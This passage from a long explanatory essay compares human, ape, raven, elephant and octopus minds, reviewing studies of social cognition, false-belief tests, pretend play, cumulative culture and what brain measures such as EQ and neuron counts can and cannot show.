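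A separate problem is that the testers were human. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies using these social tasks gave no sign that apes did worse with a human partner than with one of their own species. The apes also approached unfamiliar people and objects more readily than the children did, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. This answers the worry that the apes were nervous, but an ape can be relaxed with a person and still not understand what pointing is for.

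Dogs do better than chimpanzees on similar social tasks and worse on physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention this because people have, in a sense, bred dogs to live in human culture. The social tasks seem to measure how well an animal fits into that culture, a narrower ability than social intelligence. Wild chimpanzees keep track of allies and rivals in their own groups, and nobody has tested how well a toddler could do this.

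### The chimpanzee that seemed to beat people

On one task, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu appeared to do better than adult humans. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University showed chimpanzees and university students a touchscreen with numerals scattered across it. White squares then covered the numerals, and the chimpanzees and students had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When five numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and the students both got roughly 80% of trials right. When the numerals stayed visible for only a fifth of a second, the students fell to about 40%, but Ayumu did almost as well as before.

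The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised extensively with numerals on a touchscreen and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people more practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who then did substantially better than Ayumu. His performance is still remarkable for a chimpanzee, but it isn't evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory than people.

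Unequal practice made a chimpanzee look better than people in this case, and it may also have exaggerated the children's lead on the social tasks. It would be hard to equalize practice on those tasks, because toddlers have been interacting with people since birth.

### Do apes know what others believe?

From about the age of four, children in many societies can predict that someone will look for an object in the wrong place if it was moved while she was away. The child has to consider where the other person thinks the object is, rather than where it really is. Apes repeatedly failed versions of this test that required choosing between hiding places for food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked apes' eye movements instead.

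Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched a film in which a man saw an apelike character, King Kong, hide from him in one of two haystacks. In one version, the man then left, and Kong moved to the other haystack before running away. In another, the man saw Kong change haystacks and missed only his escape. When the man returned and walked towards the haystacks, the researchers recorded which one the ape looked at first. The correct answer was the haystack where the man had last seen Kong. Kong was no longer in either, so an ape that thought only about where he really was had no reason to prefer one. An ape also could not get both versions right by always looking at Kong's first hiding place or always at his last.

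Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have expected to find Kong. That could easily be luck (*p* = 0.098). In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box (*p* = 0.016). Overall, the 29 apes that took part in both experiments looked first at the correct place significantly more often than at the wrong one.

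The apes may have used a simple rule, that people search for things where they last saw them. To test this, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, let each of 47 apes examine a cloth barrier. For some apes the cloth was opaque, and for others it was see-through from close up, though the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man went behind such a barrier while Kong removed an object from its box. The researchers compared how long each ape looked at the box where the man had seen the object hidden with how long it looked at the other box, using the same kind of ratio as the test of octopuses' wariness.

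Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the first box, while those that had seen through it showed no preference. They must have used their own experience to judge what the man could see. But the difference was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.033), came from 30 apes, and did not appear in their first looks. Even if the difference is reliable, the apes could have worked out what the man had seen and then applied the rule about where people search, so the experiment is better evidence that apes understand what others see than that they understand what others believe.

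*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), by David Buttelmann and colleagues, tested how apes help a person rather than whether they predict where he will go. A man tried to open a box that he wrongly believed contained his object. Apes tended to choose the box that actually contained it, as if they had worked out what he wanted. When the man simply didn't know where the object was, they chose at random.

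In *Early socio-cognitive development in non-human great apes*, Padberg (2025) found that someone else's false belief can interfere with an ape's own search. The ape and a person took turns digging for rewards in a trough. If the person had not seen a reward move, the ape tended to dig closer to the old location, even though the ape had seen it move. The effect was strongest in infant apes and mild in adults.

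One reason for caution is that the eye-tracking test came from infant research, where the results have not held up. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the original method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict an action. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a larger study, tested the easier distinction between a person who knows something and a person who doesn't. Eye movements reflected the difference in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers.

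In *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*, Kano, Call and Krupenye reply that the main results in apes have held up across groups and species, perhaps because films about fights and thefts keep an ape's attention. They acknowledge that monkeys pass tests of this kind but fail one that measures whether they look longer when someone searches in an unexpected place. The same few researchers conducted most of the ape eye-tracking studies, so a replication by others would be valuable.

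Children do not all pass the standard tests at the same age either. *Understanding others' preferences* reports that several studies have found that children in Samoa do not attribute false beliefs to others until adolescence, though other findings conflict with this. One suggestion is that people there consider it improper to speculate about what others think. If so, a German five-year-old passes partly because of how German adults talk, and an ape's failure on the same test is weaker evidence of what apes could understand.

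### Changing one's mind, and pretending

Chimpanzees can also weigh how strong their evidence is. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where a reward was. Hearing a treat rattle in a shaken box was a weak clue, and seeing the treat was a strong one. The chimpanzees' choices followed a formal model of rational belief revision.

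A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), describes four experiments of this kind. In the first two, 15 chimpanzees chose a location based on one clue, received a clue pointing to the other location, and chose again. They changed their choice more often when the first clue was the weaker one. An animal that just followed the more vivid clue would do the same, so these two experiments alone don't show that chimpanzees reason about evidence.

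The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because the new information did not point to the other location. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose a container that had rattled, and then the experimenter revealed either a stone or a leaf. Unlike a leaf, a stone could have made the noise, so seeing one removed the reason to expect food. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing the stone. In a visual version, they saw what looked like food through blurry glass, then discovered either that they had been looking at a picture of an apple or that the screen was clear. They switched more often after discovering the picture.

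The chimpanzees clearly connected the stone with the noise, but they could have done so without thinking about their own beliefs. Hannah Schleihauf may therefore have claimed too much when she told ScienceAlert that this kind of response shows an awareness of why one holds a belief.

A bonobo called Kanzi provided evidence of a different ability, keeping track of something imaginary. Kanzi, who died in 2025, had learned to communicate with people through symbols and responded to spoken English. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested him with a kind of tea party. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was.

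Kanzi chose the cup that still had pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), a biologist's summary of the paper. He was not rewarded for correct choices. With pretend grapes, he was right in 31 of 45 trials. When he was offered real juice or pretend juice, he took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he probably did not think the empty cups had held real juice.

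The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggested a simpler explanation to Science Media Centre Spain. Kanzi may have ruled out the cup he saw the experimenter tip over and picked the other in case there was something in it. Adding a third cup that the experimenter never touched would help to test this. If Kanzi was only ruling out the tipped cup, he should choose the untouched cup as often as the one with pretend juice.

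Kanzi's upbringing makes it hard to generalise from him. Training with symbols may have helped him show an ability that other bonobos have, or it may have created the ability. He also followed a pretence people had set up, whereas two-year-olds routinely make up their own, as the psychologist Paul Harris pointed out to Live Science. Observers have seen wild chimpanzees carry sticks as if the sticks were babies, which suggests that apes may sometimes pretend without people, but nobody has confirmed this by experiment.

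### Three explanations of the gap

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that Darwin was wrong to see human and animal minds as continuous. They accepted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another, but thought that only people can recognise that two situations share a structure when the things in them look nothing alike. For example, a person shown two identical shoes can match them with two identical cups instead of with a cup and a pencil, because the items in each pair are the same. Some apes learn to do this too. Penn and colleagues replied that an ape could pass by noticing how much variety there is in each display, without a concept of sameness.

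If they are right, people and apes differ in kind despite being close relatives. The experiments with the stone and with Kanzi's pretend juice make such a complete break less likely, because in both cases an ape went beyond what it could see at that moment. But the experiments do not refute it, since connecting a stone with a noise is much simpler than seeing that an atom is like a solar system, and almost every ape success has a simpler explanation that nobody has fully ruled out.

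Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) proposed instead that people can take in, store and process much more information than other animals. On this view, an increase in capacity can look like a new ability. To understand "the dog that the cat scratched ran away", a listener has to remember the dog while hearing about the cat. A mind with slightly too little capacity may fail at this completely, even though it works in much the same way as one that succeeds. This would explain why apes seem to have partial versions of so many human abilities but use them less reliably.

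Herrmann and colleagues presented the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks as evidence against a general human advantage, which would count against the capacity explanation. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the tie is weak evidence about the capacity of adult humans. A bigger problem for the capacity explanation is that it can account for almost any human advantage after the fact. It needs an independent measure of capacity that predicts which tasks apes will fail.

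The remaining explanation is social learning. People copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations, which researchers call cumulative culture. A letter in Inference (2021) describes a model in which this produces a feedback loop. Individuals with larger brains can store more of what others know, which helps them survive and form larger groups. Larger groups have more knowledge to offer, so an even larger brain becomes an advantage. In the model, the loop takes off only under narrow conditions, which could be why it happened in humans and not in other apes.

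Apes do learn from each other, so this too may be a difference of degree. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees had failed to solve a puzzle box in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the solution. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, collects other evidence against a sharp division between people and animals in mind reading, imitation and cumulative culture. But no ape community has developed anything like a written language or a steam engine.

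### A child raised without culture

The three explanations predict different mental abilities in an adult who grew up healthy, fed and cared for, but with no language, no tools and nobody to copy. Herrmann and colleagues say that she would develop few distinctively human mental skills, because people build these skills from what they learn from others. If Penn and colleagues are right, she should still be able to match pairs by sameness and see other abstract likenesses, since that ability is part of the human mind itself. Cantlon and Piantadosi's view implies that she would remember more and learn faster than an ape on nearly any task.

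None of them predicts that she would invent algebra, so we couldn't tell which is right if she failed to. To find out, researchers would have to give her problems that need no taught knowledge and compare her with apes that had the same practice.

Nobody could ethically run this experiment, and real cases are poor substitutes. Children who have grown up in extreme isolation have usually also suffered neglect or abuse, so researchers cannot tell what caused their difficulties. Deaf children whose families do not sign provide better evidence. They often invent their own gestures, called homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and others have found that these children combine their gestures in regular ways without a language to copy, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the children.

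Number skills seem to depend more on what people learn from others. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. The homesigners used their fingers to communicate quantities but did not reliably show the right number of fingers for sets of more than three. Together, these findings suggest that a person without an inherited language has some human abilities and lacks others. But homesigners live among people and tools, so they have missed only part of a culture.

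Apes raised by humans provide the reverse test. Kanzi had far more human company than other bonobos and learned far more human communication, but he never learned to speak or write like a person. Biology must therefore limit how much an ape can gain from human culture. This fits all three explanations, because each involves some inherited difference between apes and people. The explanations can also be combined, since a larger memory would make it easier to copy a long procedure and a talent for analogy would help a learner apply it to something new. The evidence so far counts against upbringing as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much each inherited difference contributes.

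### How a small difference can have large consequences

Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the techniques it inherits and invents *a* new ones. If *K*ₜ is the number of techniques in generation *t*, then

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *K*ₜ + *a*

If a group invents *a* techniques per generation and passes on a fraction *r* of those it has, its number of techniques settles at *a* / (1 − *r*). With one invention per generation, a group that passes on half of its techniques ends up with 2, one that passes on 90% ends up with 10, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 100. Learners from the last two groups would be hard to tell apart in a short test, even though one group has ten times as many techniques as the other.

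The effect is even stronger if old techniques help people invent new ones. Suppose each existing technique leads to *b* more per generation, so that *r* + *b* replaces *r* in the formula. If *r* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.05, the total settles at 20. If *b* is 0.11, *r* + *b* is more than 1 and the total never stops growing. A slight improvement in copying or inventing can therefore make the number of techniques grow indefinitely instead of levelling off. The formula is far too simple to describe real history, but it shows how a small difference between individuals can have enormous consequences.

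History suggests that achievements are a poor measure of the distance between individual minds. People 50,000 years ago were probably born with much the same mental abilities as people today, but they had no farms, writing or cities. Almost all of the difference between their achievements and ours built up afterwards.

Even people with fully human minds can do badly when they lack the relevant knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia, an area where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo, which contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared the fern in a way that removed most of this substance, but the explorers probably did not. They were intelligent and fairly well equipped, but they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

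We therefore can't judge from cities and spacecraft how far a single person's mind is from a single chimpanzee's, and anyone who uses the ape–human gap to argue for superhuman minds has to allow for this. The individual difference may still be large. Apes raised among people do not learn engineering, and although toddlers and chimpanzees do equally well on physical tasks, adult humans do better. But part of an adult human's lead comes from culture, since counting, reading and schooling change what a person can do alone. Measuring the inherited difference would require comparing apes and people with similar upbringing and practice, and no experiment has done this beyond early childhood.

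## Can brain structure show how different two minds are?

Tests of octopuses and apes often go wrong because the animal is bored, had the wrong upbringing or can't work the apparatus. Comparing brains avoids these problems, since an anatomist can weigh a brain or count its neurons without giving the animal a task. But there are several ways to measure a brain, and each rests on an assumption about how brains produce ability.

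### What the measures assume

Brain mass is the simplest measure. It assumes that a gram of brain does about the same work in any species.

Measures of brain mass relative to body mass assume that a bigger body needs more brain just to run it, so only the surplus is available for anything cleverer. The best known is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected of a typical mammal of its size:

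*EQ* = *E* / (0.12 × *M*^(2/3))

where *E* is brain mass and *M* is body mass, both in grams. A mammal that weighs 65 kilograms should have a brain of about 194 grams. A person of that weight has one of about 1,400 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.2.

One weakness of EQ is that it rises when a person loses weight. This matters for elephants, whose weights vary widely. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites an EQ of 1.3 for the African elephant, while *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, gives about 2.0 for living elephants. An elephant with a 4.7-kilogram brain would have an EQ of about 1.3 if it weighed 5 tonnes and about 2.0 if it weighed 2.7 tonnes, so the choice of body weight could explain the whole difference. EQ also ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, although apes behave more flexibly.

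Counting neurons assumes that the neuron is the basic unit of information processing and that one neuron is worth about as much as another. Most recent counts use a method called the isotropic fractionator, which *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid so that the nuclei spread evenly, and count those in a small sample. A stain then shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. The total is

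*N* = *f* × *n* × *V* / *v*

where *n* is the number of nuclei in a sample of volume *v*, *V* is the volume of all the liquid, and *f* is the fraction that are neurons. The stain misses a few kinds of neuron, but too few to affect the total much.

These counts showed that brain mass is a poor guide to how many neurons a brain has. A milligram of grey matter from the cerebral cortex holds about 3,700 neurons in an elephant, 21,000 in a person and as many as 122,000 in a mouse.

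Some researchers count only the neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. They assume that this region is mainly responsible for flexible behaviour. Anatomists can also map which neurons connect to which. This wiring is probably closer than any neuron count to what makes one mind work differently from another, but it can't be reduced to a single number for ranking species.

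### Five species in several different orders

In the table below, the average brain masses for the three mammals come from *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants*, and the neuron counts for people and the elephant come from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. The chimpanzee's neuron counts are estimates based on other primates. The raven's figures come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted neurons in parrots and songbirds in 2016. The two columns that involve body mass are based on a 65-kilogram person, a 45-kilogram chimpanzee, a five-tonne elephant and a 1.2-kilogram raven.

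| Species | Brain mass | Share of body mass | EQ | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,400 g | 2.2% | 7.2 | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 350 g | 0.8% | 2.3 | about 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4,700 g | 0.1% | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2% | 1.0 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Common octopus | – | – | – | 0.5 billion | – |

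The octopus has only one entry because it has no pallium and its brain weight would leave out its arms, which contain most of its neurons.

The elephant comes first on brain mass and total neurons, but last among the four vertebrates on share of body mass. The raven comes second on share of body mass and last on EQ, even though both measures are supposed to correct for the size of the body. (The EQ formula was fitted to mammals, and a formula fitted to birds would give the raven a different score.)

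People come first in three of the five columns. If we chose those three measures for that reason, they could no longer serve as independent evidence that people are the most capable. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues came close to this problem. They had earlier proposed that mental ability is best tracked by the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Elephants have three times as many of these neurons as people, and the researchers concluded that only the number in the cortex matters. They had correctly predicted that an elephant's cortex would have fewer neurons than a person's, which counts in their favour, but the switch to the cortex still needs support from other species.

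### Why most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues analysed half the brain of one adult male elephant and doubled the results. The cerebellum held 251 billion neurons, 97.5% of all the neurons in the brain. This elephant had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in other mammals. Most of the extra neurons must be granule cells, which are tiny and tightly packed.

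Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and researchers suspect that the trunk is the reason. The trunk has no bones or joints, so it can bend anywhere along its length, and its tip is extremely sensitive. An octopus's arms are similarly hard to control, and most of its neurons are in the part of the nervous system that controls them.

The researchers present this as speculation. They also considered whether elephants' very low-pitched calls could explain their large cerebella, since bats that navigate by echoes also have unusual voices and relatively large cerebella. They dropped the idea because the bats' cerebella turned out to be large only in comparison with their small cortex. That is weak evidence about elephants, whose cerebella could have grown for a different reason.

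Comparing African and Asian elephants gives the trunk explanation some support. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* found that the cerebellum is about 15% larger, relative to the brain, in African elephants than in Asian elephants. African elephants pinch things with the tip of the trunk, while Asian elephants tend to wrap the trunk around them, and pinching may need finer control. But any other difference between the two kinds of elephant could explain the larger cerebellum equally well. Tracing which parts of the cerebellum receive signals from the trunk would be a better test.

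People can easily find an anatomical explanation for an ability they already know an animal has, even if the explanation is wrong. *Memory-Based Navigation in Elephants* attributes elephants' excellent memory for places partly to a large hippocampus densely packed with neurons. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted only about 37 million neurons in an elephant's hippocampus, at less than half the density of the grey matter in the same animal's cortex. The human hippocampus and amygdala together have about 250 million. Dense packing therefore can't be the reason elephants remember places so well. They may manage with few neurons in the hippocampus, or they may rely more on other parts of the brain.

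### Why octopus counts differ

Published counts of octopus neurons range from 30 million to 500 million, mostly because they cover different parts of the animal. The 500 million includes the arms, while Carls-Diamante gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain without the optic lobes. Adding the lobes brings the total to between 165 and 230 million. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* gives a figure within that range, 200 million cells, for the central nervous system.

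Some writers estimate that the octopus brain has about 140 million neurons. They presumably include the optic lobes, because subtracting the arms' 350 million neurons from the animal's total of 500 million leaves 150 million. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of the common octopus* gives only about 30 million, citing the zoologist J. Z. Young's 1971 anatomical work. That is low even for the brain without its optic lobes.

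An octopus has about as many neurons in its whole body, including its arms, as a dog has in its cortex, roughly half a billion. A dog's whole brain has more than two billion, so the common claim that an octopus has about as many neurons as a dog counts only the dog's cortex.

Even a perfect neuron count might mislead, because neurons differ in how much they do. *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* reports that this lobe, which the octopus uses for learning and memory, has 25 million small neurons of one type and only about 65,000 large ones. Benny Hochner's team, which mapped part of the lobe's wiring, thinks each small neuron may do the job of a single branch of a mammal's neuron, according to Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans’* (2026). If so, neuron counts overstate what the octopus brain can do compared with a mammal's. Counts may understate what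 elephant brains can do, because elephants' cortical neurons are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals, but nobody knows whether a larger neuron does more.

### Ravens without a layered cortex

The mammalian cortex mostly has six layers of cells. Birds have no such cortex, and their lineage split from that of mammals about 300 million years ago. If intelligence required a layered cortex, we would expect birds to do badly on tests that apes pass.

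In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens the set of tests that Herrmann and colleagues had used on apes and toddlers, with the equipment adapted for beaks. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old and found that their skills were already well developed at four months. The ravens scored similarly to adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, causality and all three kinds of social task, but had more trouble with the spatial tasks.

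Matching apes on the social tasks isn't especially impressive, since chimpanzees had scored only 10% on social learning. The researchers also warn that some tasks measure less than their names suggest. A raven that follows someone's gaze passes a "theory of mind" task, but it may not attribute any thoughts to the person. The two main testers had raised the birds by hand, which may have helped them. With only eight ravens, one of which stopped taking part, the study could easily have missed a real difference from apes. The results on causality and quantities are more persuasive, because apes do fairly well on those tasks.

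Corvids, the family that includes ravens and crows, have also matched apes on a simpler test. The test uses a clear tube, open at both ends, with food in the middle. An animal that reaches straight for the food bumps into the wall, so it has to hold back and go round to an opening. Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this and a related task to 567 animals of 36 species and found that species with larger brains did better, and great apes did best. But they tested few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports that all three corvid species performed like apes on the tube task, despite having far smaller brains.

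It is unclear how much this task measures. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* found that cats also do as well as apes, and that tube size affects the score. Parrots do badly on the task but are good at waiting for a better reward, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether their low scores reflect poor self-regulation or a problem with the test. We can't learn much about differences between able species from the task, since cats do as well on it as chimpanzees.

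Still, ravens do much better than their brain mass or lack of layers would suggest. Neuron counts explain part of this. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and pack them more densely into the pallium. A chimpanzee's brain weighs 25 times as much as a raven's but has only about seven times as many neurons in the cortex or pallium. A raven still has only about as many of these neurons as a macaque or baboon, so the count doesn't fully explain its performance.

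The bird pallium may also be more like a mammalian cortex than it looks. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that its fibres and cells are arranged in a way that resembles the cortex. The mistake was to infer a difference in ability from one visible difference in structure, the missing layers. Birds and mammals may still share whatever arrangement of connections an able mind needs.

### People with nearly the same brain plan

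Healthy people have the same parts of the brain in the same places, yet they differ widely in what they can do. Only a small part of this difference goes with brain size. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ.

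A correlation of 0.24 means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24² ≈ 0.06). If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the larger brain in a random pair has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The first study to use brain scans, in healthy men, reported a correlation of 0.51. Later studies mostly found much weaker correlations. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the analysis many times, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. The most extreme choices gave 0.10 and 0.37, and three-quarters of the reasonable ones gave 0.26 or less. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to report strong results, so the true figure may be a little lower.

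On the other hand, good intelligence tests tend to give higher correlations. UK Biobank, a large British health study, avoids the problem of combining different studies. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four mental tests to estimate general intelligence, the factor that reflects how far people who do well on one test also do well on others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between general intelligence and brain volume in 18,426 participants. It adds that men have substantially larger brains than women on average but differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must make up for size.

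We can't use this weak relationship among people to work out how species differ. If human brains vary with a standard deviation of about 120 grams, a chimpanzee's brain would be almost nine standard deviations below the human average, and the correlation of 0.24 would predict an IQ of about 68. Nobody thinks a chimpanzee would get that score on a human intelligence test. The calculation fails because a chimpanzee's brain is not just a small human brain, and because we can't extend the correlation to brains so far outside the range of the people measured.

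People can also manage surprisingly well with very abnormal brains. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital with a weak leg. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull and had pressed his brain into a thin layer. His IQ was 75, well below average, though the story has become famous as that of a man who lived normally with almost no brain. The scans also couldn't show how many neurons had survived, so his case is better evidence against relying on the brain's shape than against relying on neuron counts.

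In 2014, doctors found that a 24-year-old Chinese woman who had complained of dizziness had no cerebellum. She had walked unsteadily all her life and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was married and had a daughter. The cerebellum normally holds about 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons, so she had lived without around four-fifths of the usual number, with much milder effects than that figure would suggest. Her case independently supports the idea that the total number of neurons is the wrong measure.

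Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting most of one side of the brain. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had this surgery. Activity in the remaining half was organised into much the same networks as in other people, with stronger connections between them. These six were doing unusually well, and many patients have lasting difficulties. But their scans show that a brain can lose half its cortex and keep a recognisably human organisation, perhaps because the loss came early enough for the rest to adapt.

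### What goes with a large brain in cephalopods

Many researchers think that primates evolved large brains to handle complicated social lives. Most cephalopods live alone and die soon after breeding, and some eat each other, so their brains must have grown for another reason. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation they call the Asocial Brain Hypothesis.

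The hypothesis comes from a mathematical model in which brains use a lot of energy but let animals store useful knowledge. An animal that learns by trial and error can support a larger brain if what it learns brings in enough food. The model therefore predicts larger brains in complex environments that are rich in calories. It predicts little or no benefit from living in groups, because these animals don't learn from each other.

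The researchers searched 3,933 papers and found usable measurements of adult brains for 79 of the roughly 820 living species. They registered their predictions in advance. Their statistical model accounted for body size, how much each species had been studied, and how closely the species are related. Close relatives resemble each other because of shared ancestry, so treating each species as an independent case would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

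| Feature of the species | Association with brain size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in groups | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

The associations are in standard deviations of log brain size. Given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of lying within the interval. Seafloor species and species found in shallower water had clearly larger brains for their body size, but species that live in groups did not.

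The result for habitat is moderately strong. It weakened a little when the researchers separated species that live on the seafloor from those that also swim above it, and one of the two intervals just reached zero. The result for group living is less certain than the paper's title implies, because the interval includes a small positive effect. None of the octopuses counted as group-living, so the comparison depends on squid and their relatives. When the researchers analyzed those 54 species alone, they got almost the same estimate (−0.24).

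Basava and colleagues say that these correlations do not establish causes. A rich seafloor may favour larger brains, but animals with larger brains may also be better able to live there. A third trait may also go with both. For example, a soft-bodied animal that crawls among rocks might need a large brain to control its grip, whether or not the seafloor rewards learning. Habitat is also only a rough stand-in for calories and complexity, which the study didn't measure directly.

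The study also can't show that species with larger brains are cleverer. The researchers collected records of learning, hunting and defence, but considered them too patchy to support conclusions. They measured the volume of the brain and optic lobes, which leaves out the arms, where most of an octopus's neurons are. The results are therefore about where large brains are found. Connecting them with ability would require giving the same tests to many of these species, which has already proved difficult with octopuses.

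### Where anatomy does help

Neuron counts have been better predictors among closely related species. In 2022 Daniel Sol and colleagues estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and compared them with reports of wild birds feeding in new ways. Species with more neurons in the pallium tended to innovate more. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicts performance better than EQ does among non-human primates. This fits the neuron counts, because larger primate brains pack their neurons about as tightly as smaller ones, so brain size is a fair guide to neuron number.

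Comparing neuron counts works better within a group of related animals, because their brains are more alike in other ways. Two monkeys have similar neurons connected in similar ways, so if one has twice as many, it is reasonable to expect it to be more capable. But a monkey and an octopus differ in the size of their neurons, their wiring and what their neurons have to control, so we would learn very little about which was more capable from finding that they had the same number.

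Those same differences help us judge how much two minds differ in kind. The cortex holds about 19% of a person's neurons and 2% of an elephant's, the pallium holds more than half of a raven's, and the arms hold about 70% of an octopus's. These shares show that the four nervous systems divide up their work very differently, though not which animal is the most able. No healthy person's brain comes close to the octopus's arrangement, so on this measure human brains cover a small part of the range found in animals.

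Brains with different anatomy can still work in similar ways. Octopuses have a map of visual space in the brain, and some of their neurons respond to lines at particular angles, as some of ours do. Like mammals, octopuses seem to form memories by strengthening the connections between neurons, though with different molecules. Gilles Laurent, a neuroscientist who studies cuttlefish, told *Nature* that researchers may need to find out what a circuit computes before they can see the parallels. Comparing brains only by their parts and molecules could make two minds seem more different than they are.

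Ability is harder to see in anatomy because much of it depends on learning, which changes the connections between neurons. An anatomist who weighed two healthy adults' brains and counted every neuron could not tell which adult had learned to read.

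## Can different minds be placed on one scale?

Brain measurements don't give a reliable ranking of distantly related species, so a ranking would have to be based on what animals can do. Researchers could give every species many tests and average the scores, but an average is only informative if the scores have something in common, which a person's height, savings and typing speed, for example, do not.

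### What a general factor is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as the general intelligence factor, or *g*. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. It also predicts school results and job performance better than narrower abilities do on their own.

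How impressive 40% is depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that one factor can account for is

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of tests. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.33 give a share of 40%. Four tests reach the same 40% with a correlation of only 0.2. Even if the four tests had nothing to do with each other, one factor would still account for 25%, because it could simply copy one of them. A short set of tests can therefore seem to show a strong general factor when the tests are only weakly related.

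Even a real correlation can arise without a single underlying ability. Burkart and colleagues mention a model by Han van der Maas in which mental processes start out independent and then help each other develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, which make reasoning easier. By adulthood, scores on different abilities correlate, although the children had no general ability to begin with.

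### The evidence from animals

An animal might instead have a collection of specialised skills. A bird that stores food could have an excellent memory for places but be unremarkable at everything else. Some skills are also very rigid. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to restart the whole sequence. If animals had only skills like these, their scores on different tests would be unrelated.

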